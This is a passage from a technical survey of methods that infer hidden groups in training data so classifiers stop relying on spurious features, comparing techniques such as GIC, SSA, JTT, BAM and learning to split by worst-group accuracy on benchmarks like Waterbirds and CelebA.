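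2. The network becomes confident on majority examples, which then contribute little to the gradient. This slows the growth of the spurious feature and suppresses the core feature almost completely.

As d grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches 0%, even with about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. A first classifier like this would produce nearly perfect inferred groups. However, the proof of the second phase requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as d grows.

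For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the core feature if λ was large enough, using separate neurons and without forgetting the spurious feature. In the calculation, the core feature overtakes the spurious one at time

τ = log(√γ / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ], where γ = log((1 − λ) / λ)

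Here w₀ is the initial size of the core feature's weights, and τ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at τ ≈ 11 for a minority share of 20%, 18 for 5% and 59 for 1%. Real networks will not follow these numbers, but it makes sense that the rarer the minority examples are, the longer the first classifier's errors remain useful for identifying them. The stopping time therefore matters more when the correlation is weaker.

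These proofs assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn and show that the network learns it first. A two-stage method relies on the converse, that the feature learned first is spurious, and no theorem about training speed justifies that inference. If an X-ray shows an obvious fracture and only a faint hospital mark, the network would probably learn the fracture first. Its errors would then be more informative about difficult fractures than about hospitals.

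The assumption can therefore do the most damage where ordinary training already works. On MCOLOR, ERM had learned mostly the core feature, but the environments EIIL inferred caused the final classifier to stop using it.

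## Predicting the spurious attribute from a few labels, a comparison dataset or explanations

A first classifier's errors cannot show whether the feature it learned is spurious or core, which is why EIIL discarded the wrong feature on MCOLOR. Several methods published since 2022 use additional information, such as a small set of group labels, a second dataset with different group proportions, or an explanation of the classifier's decisions. Most then train on the inferred groups with GroupDRO or another robust method.

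### A few group labels

JTT, CnC and AFR use a group-labelled validation set only to choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a 2022 method by some of the designers of Learning from Failure, also trains on those labels:

1. Train a network to predict the spurious attribute, using the few labelled examples together with the unlabelled training set. This is semi-supervised learning, which commonly treats the network's confident guesses on unlabelled examples as extra labels.
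2. Predict the attribute of every training example, and combine it with the class label to form a group.
3. Train the final classifier on these groups with GroupDRO.

The labels specify which attribute SSA should predict, so it does not matter whether a network would learn that attribute first. On MCOLOR, a few labels for shape would identify shape as the spurious attribute. However, someone must already know which attribute to label.

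*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) lists SSA's worst-group accuracy as 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments. For GroupDRO with a group label on every training example, it lists 89.9%, 87.2% and 70.0%. SSA is thus within one percentage point of GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments and ahead of it on CelebA, with far fewer group labels. The CelebA validation set, for example, has 19,867 images, about an eighth as many as the training set.

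On Waterbirds, however, DFR does better with the same labelled images (92.9%), without predicting the attribute of any other image.

### PG-DRO: groups as probabilities

SSA assigns each example to one group, even when the predictor is unsure. PG-DRO, which Ghosal and Li introduced in 2023, keeps the predictor's probabilities and lets an example belong partly to several groups. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, write its loss for group g as

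L_g = (sum over i of γ_ig × ℓ_i) / (sum over i of γ_ig + ε)

Here ℓ_i is the classifier's loss on example i, γ_ig is the predicted probability that the example belongs to group g, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The class label is known, so only groups of the example's class get nonzero probability. PG-DRO then minimises the largest group loss, as GroupDRO does.

The table shows two waterbird images with invented values.

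| Image | Probability of land | Probability of water | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Leaving out ε, the two group losses are

waterbirds on land: (0.7 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.44 / 0.8 = 1.80

waterbirds on water: (0.3 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.96 / 1.2 = 0.80

Assigning each image to its likelier group would give losses of 2.0 and 0.4, which are correct if both guesses are right. If the first image actually shows water, however, the correct loss for waterbirds on water is the average of 2.0 and 0.4, or 1.2, and PG-DRO's 0.80 is closer to that than 0.4 is. Soft groups reduce the error from a wrong prediction, but they also make the groups' losses look more similar than they are when the predictions are right.

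This works best if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the images given a probability of 0.7 belong to the group. The numerator is then the expected total loss of the group's members, and the denominator is the expected number of members.

### GIC: comparing two datasets

Han and Zou's own method, Group Inference via data Comparison (GIC), uses a second dataset in place of attribute labels. The groups must have different proportions in the two datasets. GIC trains a classifier whose output a serves as the inferred attribute, and its objective is to maximise

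I(y; a) + γ × KL( P_train(y | a) ‖ P_comparison(y | a) )

The correlation term, I(y; a), is the mutual information between the label and the inferred attribute in the training data. The spurious term is a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. It favors an attribute whose relation to the label differs between the datasets. A core feature has the same relation to the label in both, so the spurious term is zero for it. The constant γ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

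Mutual information is hard to estimate, so in practice GIC minimises an objective equal to the cross-entropy between the label and the inferred attribute minus γ times the spurious term.

The comparison dataset acts as a second environment, which the pooled data in Lin and colleagues' example lacked. The table gives the loss for that example and for two benchmarks, with γ = 10, the value Han and Zou used on Waterbirds and CelebA. For processes A and B, the training set is the first environment and the comparison set is the second. For the benchmarks, the comparison set is the validation set. All values assume an ideal classifier that predicts each attribute without error and whose probabilities match the training frequencies.

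| Data | Candidate attribute | Cross-entropy | Spurious term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | Shape (core) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Process A | Colour (spurious) | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.06 |
| Process B | Colour (core) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Process B | Shape (spurious) | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | Bird (core) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Background (spurious) | 0.17 | 0.37 | −3.6 |
| CelebA | Hair colour (core) | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
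| CelebA | Gender (spurious) | 0.36 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |

(Han and Zou list proportions for the Waterbirds comparison set that add up to 110%. The table uses the even split of backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues describe, and assumes the same share of waterbirds as in training.)

The spurious attribute has the lower objective value under both processes, so GIC should succeed on both MCOLOR and ColorMNIST if it has the environments to compare. With γ = 1, it would wrongly choose colour under process B. The size of γ therefore matters when the environments differ only slightly.

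### When the two datasets have similar proportions

CelebA is the difficult case because gender's relation to hair colour barely changes from the training set to the validation set. Among women, 24.2% are blond in the training set and 25.2% in the validation set; among men, 2.0% and 2.2% are. The spurious term for gender is therefore about 2,000 times smaller than the one for background in Waterbirds. Based on its objective alone, GIC should find hair colour, which would make the inferred attribute a copy of the label.

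Han and Zou acknowledge that GIC reduces to an ordinary classifier when the proportions are the same. Yet it did well on CelebA, probably because of how they trained it. The GIC classifier is a single layer, trained for 15 passes, on top of a network that had learned its features from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and had never trained on CelebA. Gender may be easier than hair colour to learn from those features in so few passes. Similarly, GEORGE's CelebA clusters improved greatly when Sohoni and colleagues used features from a pretrained network.

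To test the effect of the proportions, Han and Zou used true group labels to build four comparison sets from the CelebA validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose as the comparison set became less like the training set. The set nearly identical to the training data still outperformed ERM, but its results varied more between runs. They suggest that when the comparison and training sets don't differ, the spurious term favours either a spurious or a core feature at random.

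They also enlarged a small difference without using group labels. After running GIC once, they repeated images from the two smallest inferred groups in the comparison set until each was as large as the second-largest group, then ran GIC again. With subsampling as the second stage, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 86.1% to 89.1%.

When no separate dataset is available, GIC can compare the training set with a sample containing equal numbers of an ERM classifier's errors and correct predictions. On ColorMNIST, this worked about as well as comparing with the validation set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a sample from the training set alone would have been too small, so Han and Zou drew it from the training and validation sets combined. The approach also relies on the ERM classifier's errors, a weakness that a separate comparison dataset is meant to remove.

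A comparison set is easier to collect without class labels. When it has none, GIC replaces the label in the spurious term with the image's features. Han and Zou prove that the new term is a lower bound on the original one, but the proof assumes that the images in each inferred group have the same distribution of features in both datasets. That assumption fails on Waterbirds if the inferred attribute is the bird, because each class has a different mix of backgrounds in the training and validation sets. If the features record only bird and background, the new term is 0.49 for the bird and 0.37 for the background, so it wrongly favours the bird. But in the experiments, removing the labels reduced performance by only 0.9 points on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. This is another sign that GIC's performance depends largely on the features and the short training.

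### How accurate GIC's groups are

Han and Zou measure group inference by precision and recall on the minority groups. Precision is the share of inferred minority examples that belong to the minority, and recall is the share of true minority examples that the method finds. GIC's recall was over 60% on all four of their datasets, and over 80% on ColorMNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. Its precision was higher than ERM's and EIIL's on almost all of the four datasets.

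High recall can still leave an inferred group badly mixed. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women. A method that correctly identified 80% of the blond men and misclassified only 5% of the blond women as men would put about 1,110 men and 1,144 women in its "blond men" group.

On CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's errors were women whom it labelled as men, and many of these women had short hair or wore hats. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the errors were water backgrounds that it labelled as land, often because they contained trees or other greenery. Han and Zou call this pattern semantic consistency, because GIC groups images by what they look like even where the human label differs.

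The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with groups inferred by three methods and with known groups. "Upsampling" repeats examples from the inferred minority, as JTT does. "Mixup" blends pairs of training examples that share either a class or an attribute, but not both. With known groups, this method is called LISA.

| Second stage | Dataset | ERM errors | EIIL groups | GIC groups | Known groups |
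|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Waterbirds | 75.6 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 89.9 |
| Subsampling | Waterbirds | 79.4 | 81.9 | 83.5 | – |
| Upsampling | Waterbirds | 83.8 | 81.3 | 84.1 | – |
| Mixup | Waterbirds | 82.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| GroupDRO | CelebA | 77.2 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
| Subsampling | CelebA | 78.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 | – |
| Upsampling | CelebA | 81.5 | 84.8 | 87.2 | – |
| Mixup | CelebA | 80.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

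GIC has the highest score among the inferred groups in every row, though two of its leads are under half a point. The choice of second stage often makes a larger difference. On Waterbirds, replacing EIIL's groups with GIC's adds 0.6 to 3.0 points, while replacing GroupDRO with Mixup adds 6.1 points to GIC's result.

Han and Zou say that GIC with Mixup beats every method without group labels on all four datasets, but in their table CnC scores higher on Waterbirds, at 88.5%. They also used a group-labelled validation set to decide when to stop training GIC's final classifier. Without that, the Waterbirds result drops from 86.3% to 80.1%.

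### Clustering heatmaps

An explanation method can show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) uses such explanations to sort a whole dataset. Delzer and Bender describe it as follows:

1. For every image, compute a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. One way to do this starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. If a neuron has a score of 8 and two others contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they receive 6 and 2.
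2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between heatmaps h_i and h_j can be exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.
3. Use the links to give each heatmap a position in a few dimensions, so that strongly linked heatmaps lie close together, and cluster the positions.
4. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide which ones reflect a spurious attribute.

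A person therefore labels a few clusters instead of thousands of images. In Delzer and Bender's illustration, half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red and all the other digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros form two clear clusters, one where the classifier relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

SpRAy did much worse in their main experiments, where it handled complex features and severe imbalance poorly. Most of the training sets had 800 images, with only 8 in the smallest group. If the method links each heatmap to ten neighbours, each of those eight would have at least three links to heatmaps from other groups, which makes a separate cluster unlikely. Gender in CelebA was hard for SpRAy because a classifier can recognise it from hair, beard, eyebrows or make-up, so the heatmaps have no single region in common.

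*ExMap* also clusters heatmaps and uses the clusters directly as inferred groups for robust training. This takes less work than having a person inspect the clusters, but there is no check that a cluster reflects a spurious attribute and not, say, one of two ways of recognising the same bird.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can also miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the overall colours of an image. Heatmaps also cannot highlight something absent, such as water when a classifier predicts "landbird" because the image contains none. As a partial remedy, Delzer and Bender propose clustering scores from deeper layers of the network, where concepts that overlap in the image may be easier to separate.

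In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, Bender and colleagues use a generative model to alter each image slightly until the classifier changes its prediction. A person or another trusted classifier then judges whether the true class has changed. If a blond woman becomes a blond man and the classifier now predicts "not blond", the judge rejects the change, and the altered image joins the training data with the label "blond". The method uses no heatmaps or group labels, and the judge only has to recognise the class, not name the spurious attribute. These judgements add information about the core feature that the original inputs and labels do not contain.

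### Banks of concepts and concepts from a diffusion model

DISC (2023) partitions the data using a bank of concepts that might be spurious, such as water or snow. Named concepts are easier for a person to check than unlabelled clusters. Han and Zou object that building such a bank requires prior knowledge that may be hard to obtain, and a bank without the relevant attribute is of little use.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, learn the concepts from the images instead. They use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. An encoder compresses each image into a small set of concept features, and the diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image from them. This encourages each concept to stand for a separate visual property. The method then looks for the spurious ones:

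1. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from the concepts.
2. In each class, keep the images that the classifier gets right with the most confidence, and average each concept over them.
3. Score each concept by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one class or the other.
4. Take the concepts that score highest in both classes as spurious, and use them to give each image an attribute value.
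5. Train with GroupDRO on the combinations of class and attribute value.

On CelebA, swapping the selected concept between two images changed the apparent gender of the face and left most other details unchanged, so the method had found something close to the intended attribute. But the third step scores how useful a concept is to the classifier, not whether it is spurious. On MCOLOR, the most useful concept would be colour, so the method would probably make the same mistake as EIIL.

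GroupDRO with the mined labels raised worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and from 67.4% to 84.4% on CelebA. Groups from XRM gave similar results in the same set-up, 86.3% and 84.6%. The full system reached 90.8% and 91.8%. It combines both sets of groups and adds a second network branch that learns the spurious attribute, so that training can remove it from the features used to predict the class. Zhao and colleagues copied most of their competitors' scores from earlier papers, many of which used a ResNet-50, while their own experiments used a vision transformer. They also chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

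### AGRO: groups that raise the loss

AGRO (Paranjape et al., 2023) trains a group predictor and a robust classifier against each other, without trying to recover a particular attribute. The predictor gives each example soft group memberships, as in PG-DRO, but adjusts them to increase the classifier's group losses, which the classifier learns to reduce.

In the earlier example with two waterbirds, the predictor could raise the larger group loss from 1.80 to 2.0 by moving the second image entirely out of the "land" group. Its objective doesn't reward it for identifying the background correctly. EIIL also searches for groups that expose a weakness, but only once, against a fixed classifier. AGRO's groups change as the classifier improves, so they can reveal a second weakness after the classifier no longer has the first.

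If the group predictor were unconstrained, it would group together the examples with the highest losses, much as CVaR DRO does. These may be mislabelled or unusually difficult images with no spurious attribute in common. Predicting groups from the input limits this problem, because similar examples tend to receive similar memberships.

### Accurate groups or useful groups?

Han and Zou argue that better robustness requires more precise group inference. Their main evidence is that the same second stage performs worse with inferred groups than with known ones. GroupDRO scores 9.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 5.1 points lower on CelebA when it uses GIC's inferred groups instead of the known groups.

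In AGRO, by contrast, a grouping is good if training on it improves the classifier, whatever attribute it matches. Shen and colleagues take a similar view in a variant of PG-DRO. They adjust the group predictor so that the classifier trained on its groups has a low worst-group loss on labelled validation data, and they add a penalty to keep the predicted group proportions realistic. They say the predictor does not need to be accurate. In tests where the data within one group also changed between training and test, replacing the penalty on proportions with one that rewards accurate predictions made little difference. In the same tests, AGRO did worse than ERM on two of three datasets.

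Some of Han and Zou's own results also suggest that more accurate inferred attributes aren't always better. They argue that semantic consistency helps Mixup. Blending a blond woman with a short-haired woman whom GIC mistook for a man does more to break the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance than blending her with a long-haired blond man, which leaves long hair in the picture. The same mistake harms subsampling, because it puts blond women in the group that should contain blond men. The evidence that it helps Mixup is weak, though. GIC with Mixup beats LISA by only 0.1 points on CelebA, well within the noise, and trails it on the other three datasets.

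Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing only the attribute labels while keeping their two-branch training method and its settings fixed. They left out XRM's groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Mined from concepts | 83.3 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| True | 90.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

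Random labels are useless, so the groups must carry some information about the spurious attribute, but how much their accuracy matters depends on the dataset. Replacing the mined labels with true ones adds 7.1 points on Waterbirds but only 1.1 on CelebA, which is less than the variation between runs. The mined labels on CelebA were good enough even though they were far from perfect. If the groups follow the usual numbering, their recall is 50.3% for blond men, the smallest group, and 98.7% for blond women. The inferred group of blond men would then contain about 698 men and 297 women, which makes it fairly pure but leaves out about half of the blond men.

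These scores also favour human labels, because each benchmark measures accuracy on groups that people defined. If AGRO found a real weakness unrelated to gender, fixing it might not raise the CelebA score. A developer who knows that backgrounds will change after deployment has good reason to want accurate background labels, and a small labelled set for SSA or DFR is probably the simplest way to get them. If the developer does not know what will change, they have no true attribute to compare the inferred groups with and can judge those groups only by how the trained classifier performs.

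## Choosing models when no example carries a group label

JTT and most of the other inference methods train without group labels but need them on a validation set to choose stopping times and other settings. For MultiNLI, that means labeling 82,462 sentence pairs. Pezeshki and colleagues object that a group-inference method is supposed to discover these labels, and they designed XRM to work without them.

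### The effect of removing the validation labels

The table shows the worst-group accuracies (%) that Pezeshki and colleagues list for LfF and JTT, with and without a group-labelled validation set. The last row is their own ERM baseline.

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Yes | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 50.3 | 68.9 |
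| LfF | No | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.2 | 56.9 |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 76.2 |
| JTT | No | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| ERM | No | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 63.9 |

Without group labels, LfF and JTT both score lower on average than ordinary training. Their rows in the table come from earlier papers, though, so this is not a controlled experiment. On CivilComments, for example, Liu and colleagues reported 69.3% for JTT and 58.8% for LfF, well above the figures in the table.

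Other published figures are lower still. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, list 40.6% for JTT and 24.4% for LfF on CelebA, also taken from previous work. For LfF on Waterbirds they list 44.1%, 31 points below the figure in the table, although neither figure relies on group labels. Without group labels, the settings have to be chosen by some other criterion, and the result depends heavily on which one is used.

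On CelebA, choosing models by average validation accuracy strongly favours the less robust classifier. The JTT classifier chosen with group labels has an average accuracy of 88.0%, and the one chosen without them has 95.9%. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images, so losing 32.8 points on them lowers the average by less than 0.3 points. Repeating the training examples that JTT's first-stage classifier got wrong lowers the average far more, because it reduces accuracy on the larger groups.

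Choosing models with true group labels is still common. The comparison published in November 2025 with SCER, another method for raising worst-group accuracy, uses them to choose the model for every method.

### Using class accuracy instead

When Pezeshki and colleagues have no group labels, they choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the classifier's worst class. A class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-class accuracy cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy, and it can be much higher. In CelebA, for example, men make up about 5.7% of the blond people, so a classifier that correctly classifies 92% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men has an accuracy of 89% on the blond class.

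ERM tests this criterion cleanly because it never uses groups in training, so only the selection changes. Over the seven datasets in Pezeshki and colleagues' main comparison, ERM's worst-group accuracy averages 58.3% with worst-class selection, 60.1% with selection by XRM's inferred groups, and 60.8% with selection by true groups. True group labels made no difference on Waterbirds but added 6.8 points on CivilComments. Selecting without them probably hurts a robust method more than ERM, since the robust method's settings change worst-group accuracy more.

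Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose stopping training when the classes have the most similar accuracies. Their score is the average difference over all pairs of the C classes:

ClassDiff = (sum over pairs i < j of |Acc_i − Acc_j|) / (number of pairs)

They prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, then ClassDiff is at most ε, because each class's accuracy must lie between those of its best and worst groups. A small ClassDiff is necessary for similar group accuracies but does not guarantee them. On the balanced Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that looks only at the background gets half of each class right, so its ClassDiff is 0, but its worst-group accuracy is also 0. Its worst-class accuracy of 50% would reveal the problem on this set, but not on a validation set with the training proportions, where it would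 score about 95% on both classes.

On all four benchmarks, worst-group validation accuracy was highest roughly where the class difference was lowest. Li and colleagues saw the same relation in every artificial dataset they tried, with various sizes and proportions of classes and groups. They add that the class difference must not merely fluctuate around the same value throughout training for this to hold. CelebA suits the score well because its one small group, blond men, is in the blond class, so a classifier that does poorly on them also tends to do worse on blond people than on everyone else.

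The next table compares JTT's worst-group accuracy under different ways of choosing its settings.

| Basis for the choice | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | Pezeshki and colleagues (copied) | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 |
| No group labels | Bao and Barzilay (partly copied) | 62.5 | 40.6 | 64.4 |
| True groups | Li and colleagues | 86.8 | 78.7 | 68.1 |
| Class difference | Li and colleagues | 87.1 | 75.4 | 66.5 |

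When models are selected by class difference, JTT averages 76.3% over these datasets, only 1.5 points less than with true groups and about 15 points more than in Pezeshki and colleagues' list. Most of the collapse therefore seems to come from poor selection criteria rather than the lack of group labels. However, Li and colleagues took settings such as the learning rate and regularisation strength from earlier work, mainly JTT, whose designers had tuned it with group labels, so the settings may still reflect some group information.

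### BAM: making the stopping time matter less

Another way to manage without labels is to make the result less sensitive to the settings. JTT depends on stopping its first classifier before it memorises the minority examples. Li and colleagues' own method, BAM (short for bias amplification), gives the training loss another way to fit those examples:

1. Give every training example i its own list of adjustable numbers b_i, one per class, all starting at zero. Train the network f and these numbers together to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x_i) + λb_i, y_i).
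2. Remove the added numbers and collect the training examples that the network misclassifies without them.
3. Continue training the same network on a dataset that repeats those examples μ times.
4. Stop where the class difference on validation data is smallest. If group labels are available, stop at the highest worst-group accuracy instead.

With λ = 0, the first step is ordinary training. With larger λ, the added numbers b_i do more of the fitting on hard examples. A gradient step of size η changes b_i by ηλ times the prediction error, and the loss multiplies b_i by λ again, so the correction to the output grows by ηλ² times the error. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 50, ηλ² is 0.25. One step then adds 0.225 to the correct label's output if the network gives that label a probability of 0.1, but only 0.0025 if the probability is 0.99. A minority example soon has a large correction of its own, which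 leaves little error for the network to learn from.

Li and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by plotting the learned numbers, which were generally larger for minority images. They also found that, without the added numbers, lengthening the first stage from 80 passes to 120 lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 68.9%. With λ = 70, the same change lowered it only from 88.8% to 88.5%. Changing λ within a wide range also made little difference.

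BAM reached worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds, 80.1% on CelebA, 70.8% on MultiNLI and 79.3% on CivilComments when models were selected by class difference. Selection by true groups gave 89.2%, 83.5%, 71.2% and 79.3%. The CelebA result is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. The four label-free results average 79.8%, close to the 80.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues report for GroupDRO with XRM's groups. The CivilComments scores need caution because JTT scored 77.7% there in Li and colleagues' own run, over eight points more than its designers had published.

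### Learning to split

A third approach is to infer groups for the validation set as well as the training set, then choose settings by the worst accuracy over those groups. Bao and Barzilay do this with learning to split (LS), which searches for a division of the data that a classifier cannot generalise across. It uses two networks, a Splitter and a Predictor:

1. The Splitter assigns each example to a training part or a testing part, at random in the first round.
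2. A new Predictor learns the labels from the training part, with a third of it held back to decide when to stop.
3. The Predictor classifies the testing part. The Splitter then learns to move the examples it got right into the training part and to leave the errors where they are.
4. The process repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

Some divisions make a Predictor fail for trivial reasons, such as a tiny training part or a part that holds all the examples of one class. The Splitter's objective therefore includes one penalty that keeps about 75% of the data in the training part and another that keeps the mix of labels in each part close to that of the whole dataset. The second penalty pushes towards the label balance that Chen and colleagues require of inferred groups.

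On MultiNLI, a Predictor's accuracy on the testing part fell from 79.4% with a random split to 27.8% with the split LS learned. LS had found the known spurious attribute, negation words, without any information about it. Most sentence pairs with a negation word were contradictions in the learned training part, but most were not in the testing part.

Bao and Barzilay then ran GroupDRO with one group for each combination of label and part. To choose settings, they applied the Splitter to the validation data and took the worst accuracy over the resulting groups. The worst accuracy over the true groups was 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI. They report an average gain of 23.4 points over earlier methods without group labels. Much of that gain is due to how badly the settings for those methods had been chosen. LS averages 80.5% over the three datasets, only about four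 points more than JTT with the class difference.

The 75% share is itself a setting, based on research suggesting that human minority groups typically make up a quarter of a population. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images are minority examples. Bao and Barzilay fitted the Splitter to the training and validation images together. Because the validation set is balanced, minority images make up about 14% of the combined data, which probably helped LS.

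When Pezeshki and colleagues varied the assumed share and the Predictor's stopping rule, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose or fell by up to 7 points. One run of LS took about 20 hours on this small dataset, so trying many settings takes a long time.

LS can also treat mislabeled examples as a minority group. When Bao and Barzilay gave 10% or 20% of MNIST digits a wrong label, LS put over 99% of those digits in the test split. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group would then favor models that reproduce the wrong labels.

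### uLA: a fixed stand-in for the spurious attribute

LfF trains its biased network alongside the final one, so the biased network is still changing during evaluation of the final one. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) avoids this with a network pretrained by self-supervised learning, which learns features from the inputs without labels. This network's predictions stand in for the spurious attribute. They stay fixed, so they can also define the validation score used to choose the settings and the stopping time.

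The method, called uLA, starts the final classifier from the same pretrained network and fine-tunes it with logit adjustment. During training, it adds to each class's output the logarithm of that class's frequency among examples with the same predicted attribute. If the predicted attribute matched the background in Waterbirds exactly, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds would have the value "water". Logit adjustment would then raise the waterbird output by log(1,057/184), or about 1.75, relative to the landbird output. Because the adjustment supplies this advantage, the classifier does not have to learn it from the background and can learn other features that distinguish the birds. uLA removes the adjustment at test time.

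The assumption is that the pretrained network's predictions follow the spurious attribute more closely than the core feature, which here is the bird's shape. If they mostly followed shape, the inferred minority would be birds with unusual shapes, and both training and the validation score would use the wrong groups.

### EVaLS: inferred environments only for validation

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, give the inferred groups a smaller job. Their method, EVaLS, uses them to choose settings but not to train:

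1. Take a network trained with ERM and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Divide the validation set at random into two parts.
3. In each class of the first part, find the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. Retrain the last layer on these examples only.
4. Use EIIL to divide each class of the second part into two environments. Choose k and the other settings by the worst accuracy over all the environments.

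The third step should bring the groups closer to balance because minority examples are more common at the high-loss end and majority examples at the low-loss end. Ghaznavi and colleagues work out when this can succeed. Suppose that the minority makes up a share ε of a class, and that the network's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with means μ_min and μ_maj and standard deviations σ_min and σ_maj. If the minority's scores are more spread out than the majority's, some pair of tails always contains equal amounts of both groups. If they are less spread out, the conditions include

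ε ≥ sigmoid( −(μ_maj − μ_min)² / [2(σ_maj² − σ_min²)] − log(σ_maj / σ_min) )

This means that at some score, minority examples must be at least as common as majority ones. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and means 4 apart, the right-hand side is 3.4%, so a 5% minority is large enough. With means 3 apart, it is 10%, so a 5% minority is too small. The sampling therefore works only if the network separates the groups well.

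Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested EVaLS-GL, which differs from EVaLS only in using true group labels to choose settings, so comparing the two shows how much the validation labels help. EVaLS and EVaLS-GL reached worst-group accuracies of 88.4% and 89.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% and 84.6% on CelebA, and 82.1% and 83.5% on UrbanCars, an image dataset with more than one spurious attribute. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

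CelebA is more informative than Waterbirds because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Retraining on almost any class-balanced sample from the Waterbirds validation set would weaken the correlation.

EVaLS does not work on MultiNLI or CivilComments. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the minority's share of a class differs between the two environments that EVaLS infers. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with a spurious correlation, but was only 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments and between 1 and 2 points in two classes of MultiNLI. Environments this similar cannot be used to tell which classifier neglects the minority. Computing the difference requires the true group labels, so someone without them cannot directly check whether EVaLS suits their data.

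Inferring environments for validation has the same weakness as inferring them for training with EIIL. On MCOLOR, selecting models by their performance on the worst inferred environment would favour a classifier based on shape, the spurious feature. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to make a trained network rely less on whatever shortcut it has learned, and do not claim to identify which features are spurious.

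### Two proposals from 2026

Garg and colleagues use inferred groups to decide how deep to make their tree-shaped classifier. At each level, the tree divides the training examples into an easy branch, for those it classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. To score a tree, they sort the validation examples by the second-level branch that the tree assigns them to, and take the lowest accuracy over these branches. They keep a deeper tree only if

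new score ≥ p* − 1.96 × √(p*(1 − p*) / n)

where p* is the best score so far and n is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. With p* = 0.85 and n = 100, a drop of up to 7 points is acceptable. With n = 1,000, the limit is 2.2 points. The tolerance stops a few unlucky examples from ending the process early.

Garg and colleagues report that this score closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks, but the two measure different things. All the examples in a branch have the same predicted class, so the branch's accuracy is the share that truly belong to that class. Suppose a tree sends 40 of 50 blond men to a "hard blond" branch, together with 40 dark-haired people, and classifies the other ten men as not blond. It classifies 80% of the blond men correctly, but the branch's accuracy is 50%.

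In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do use group labels for validation, but they question when to apply them. Training produces a series of saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, and selection normally compares them using the last layer each had during training. A checkpoint with useful features but a badly biased last layer will then be rejected, even if retraining that layer would have made it the best.

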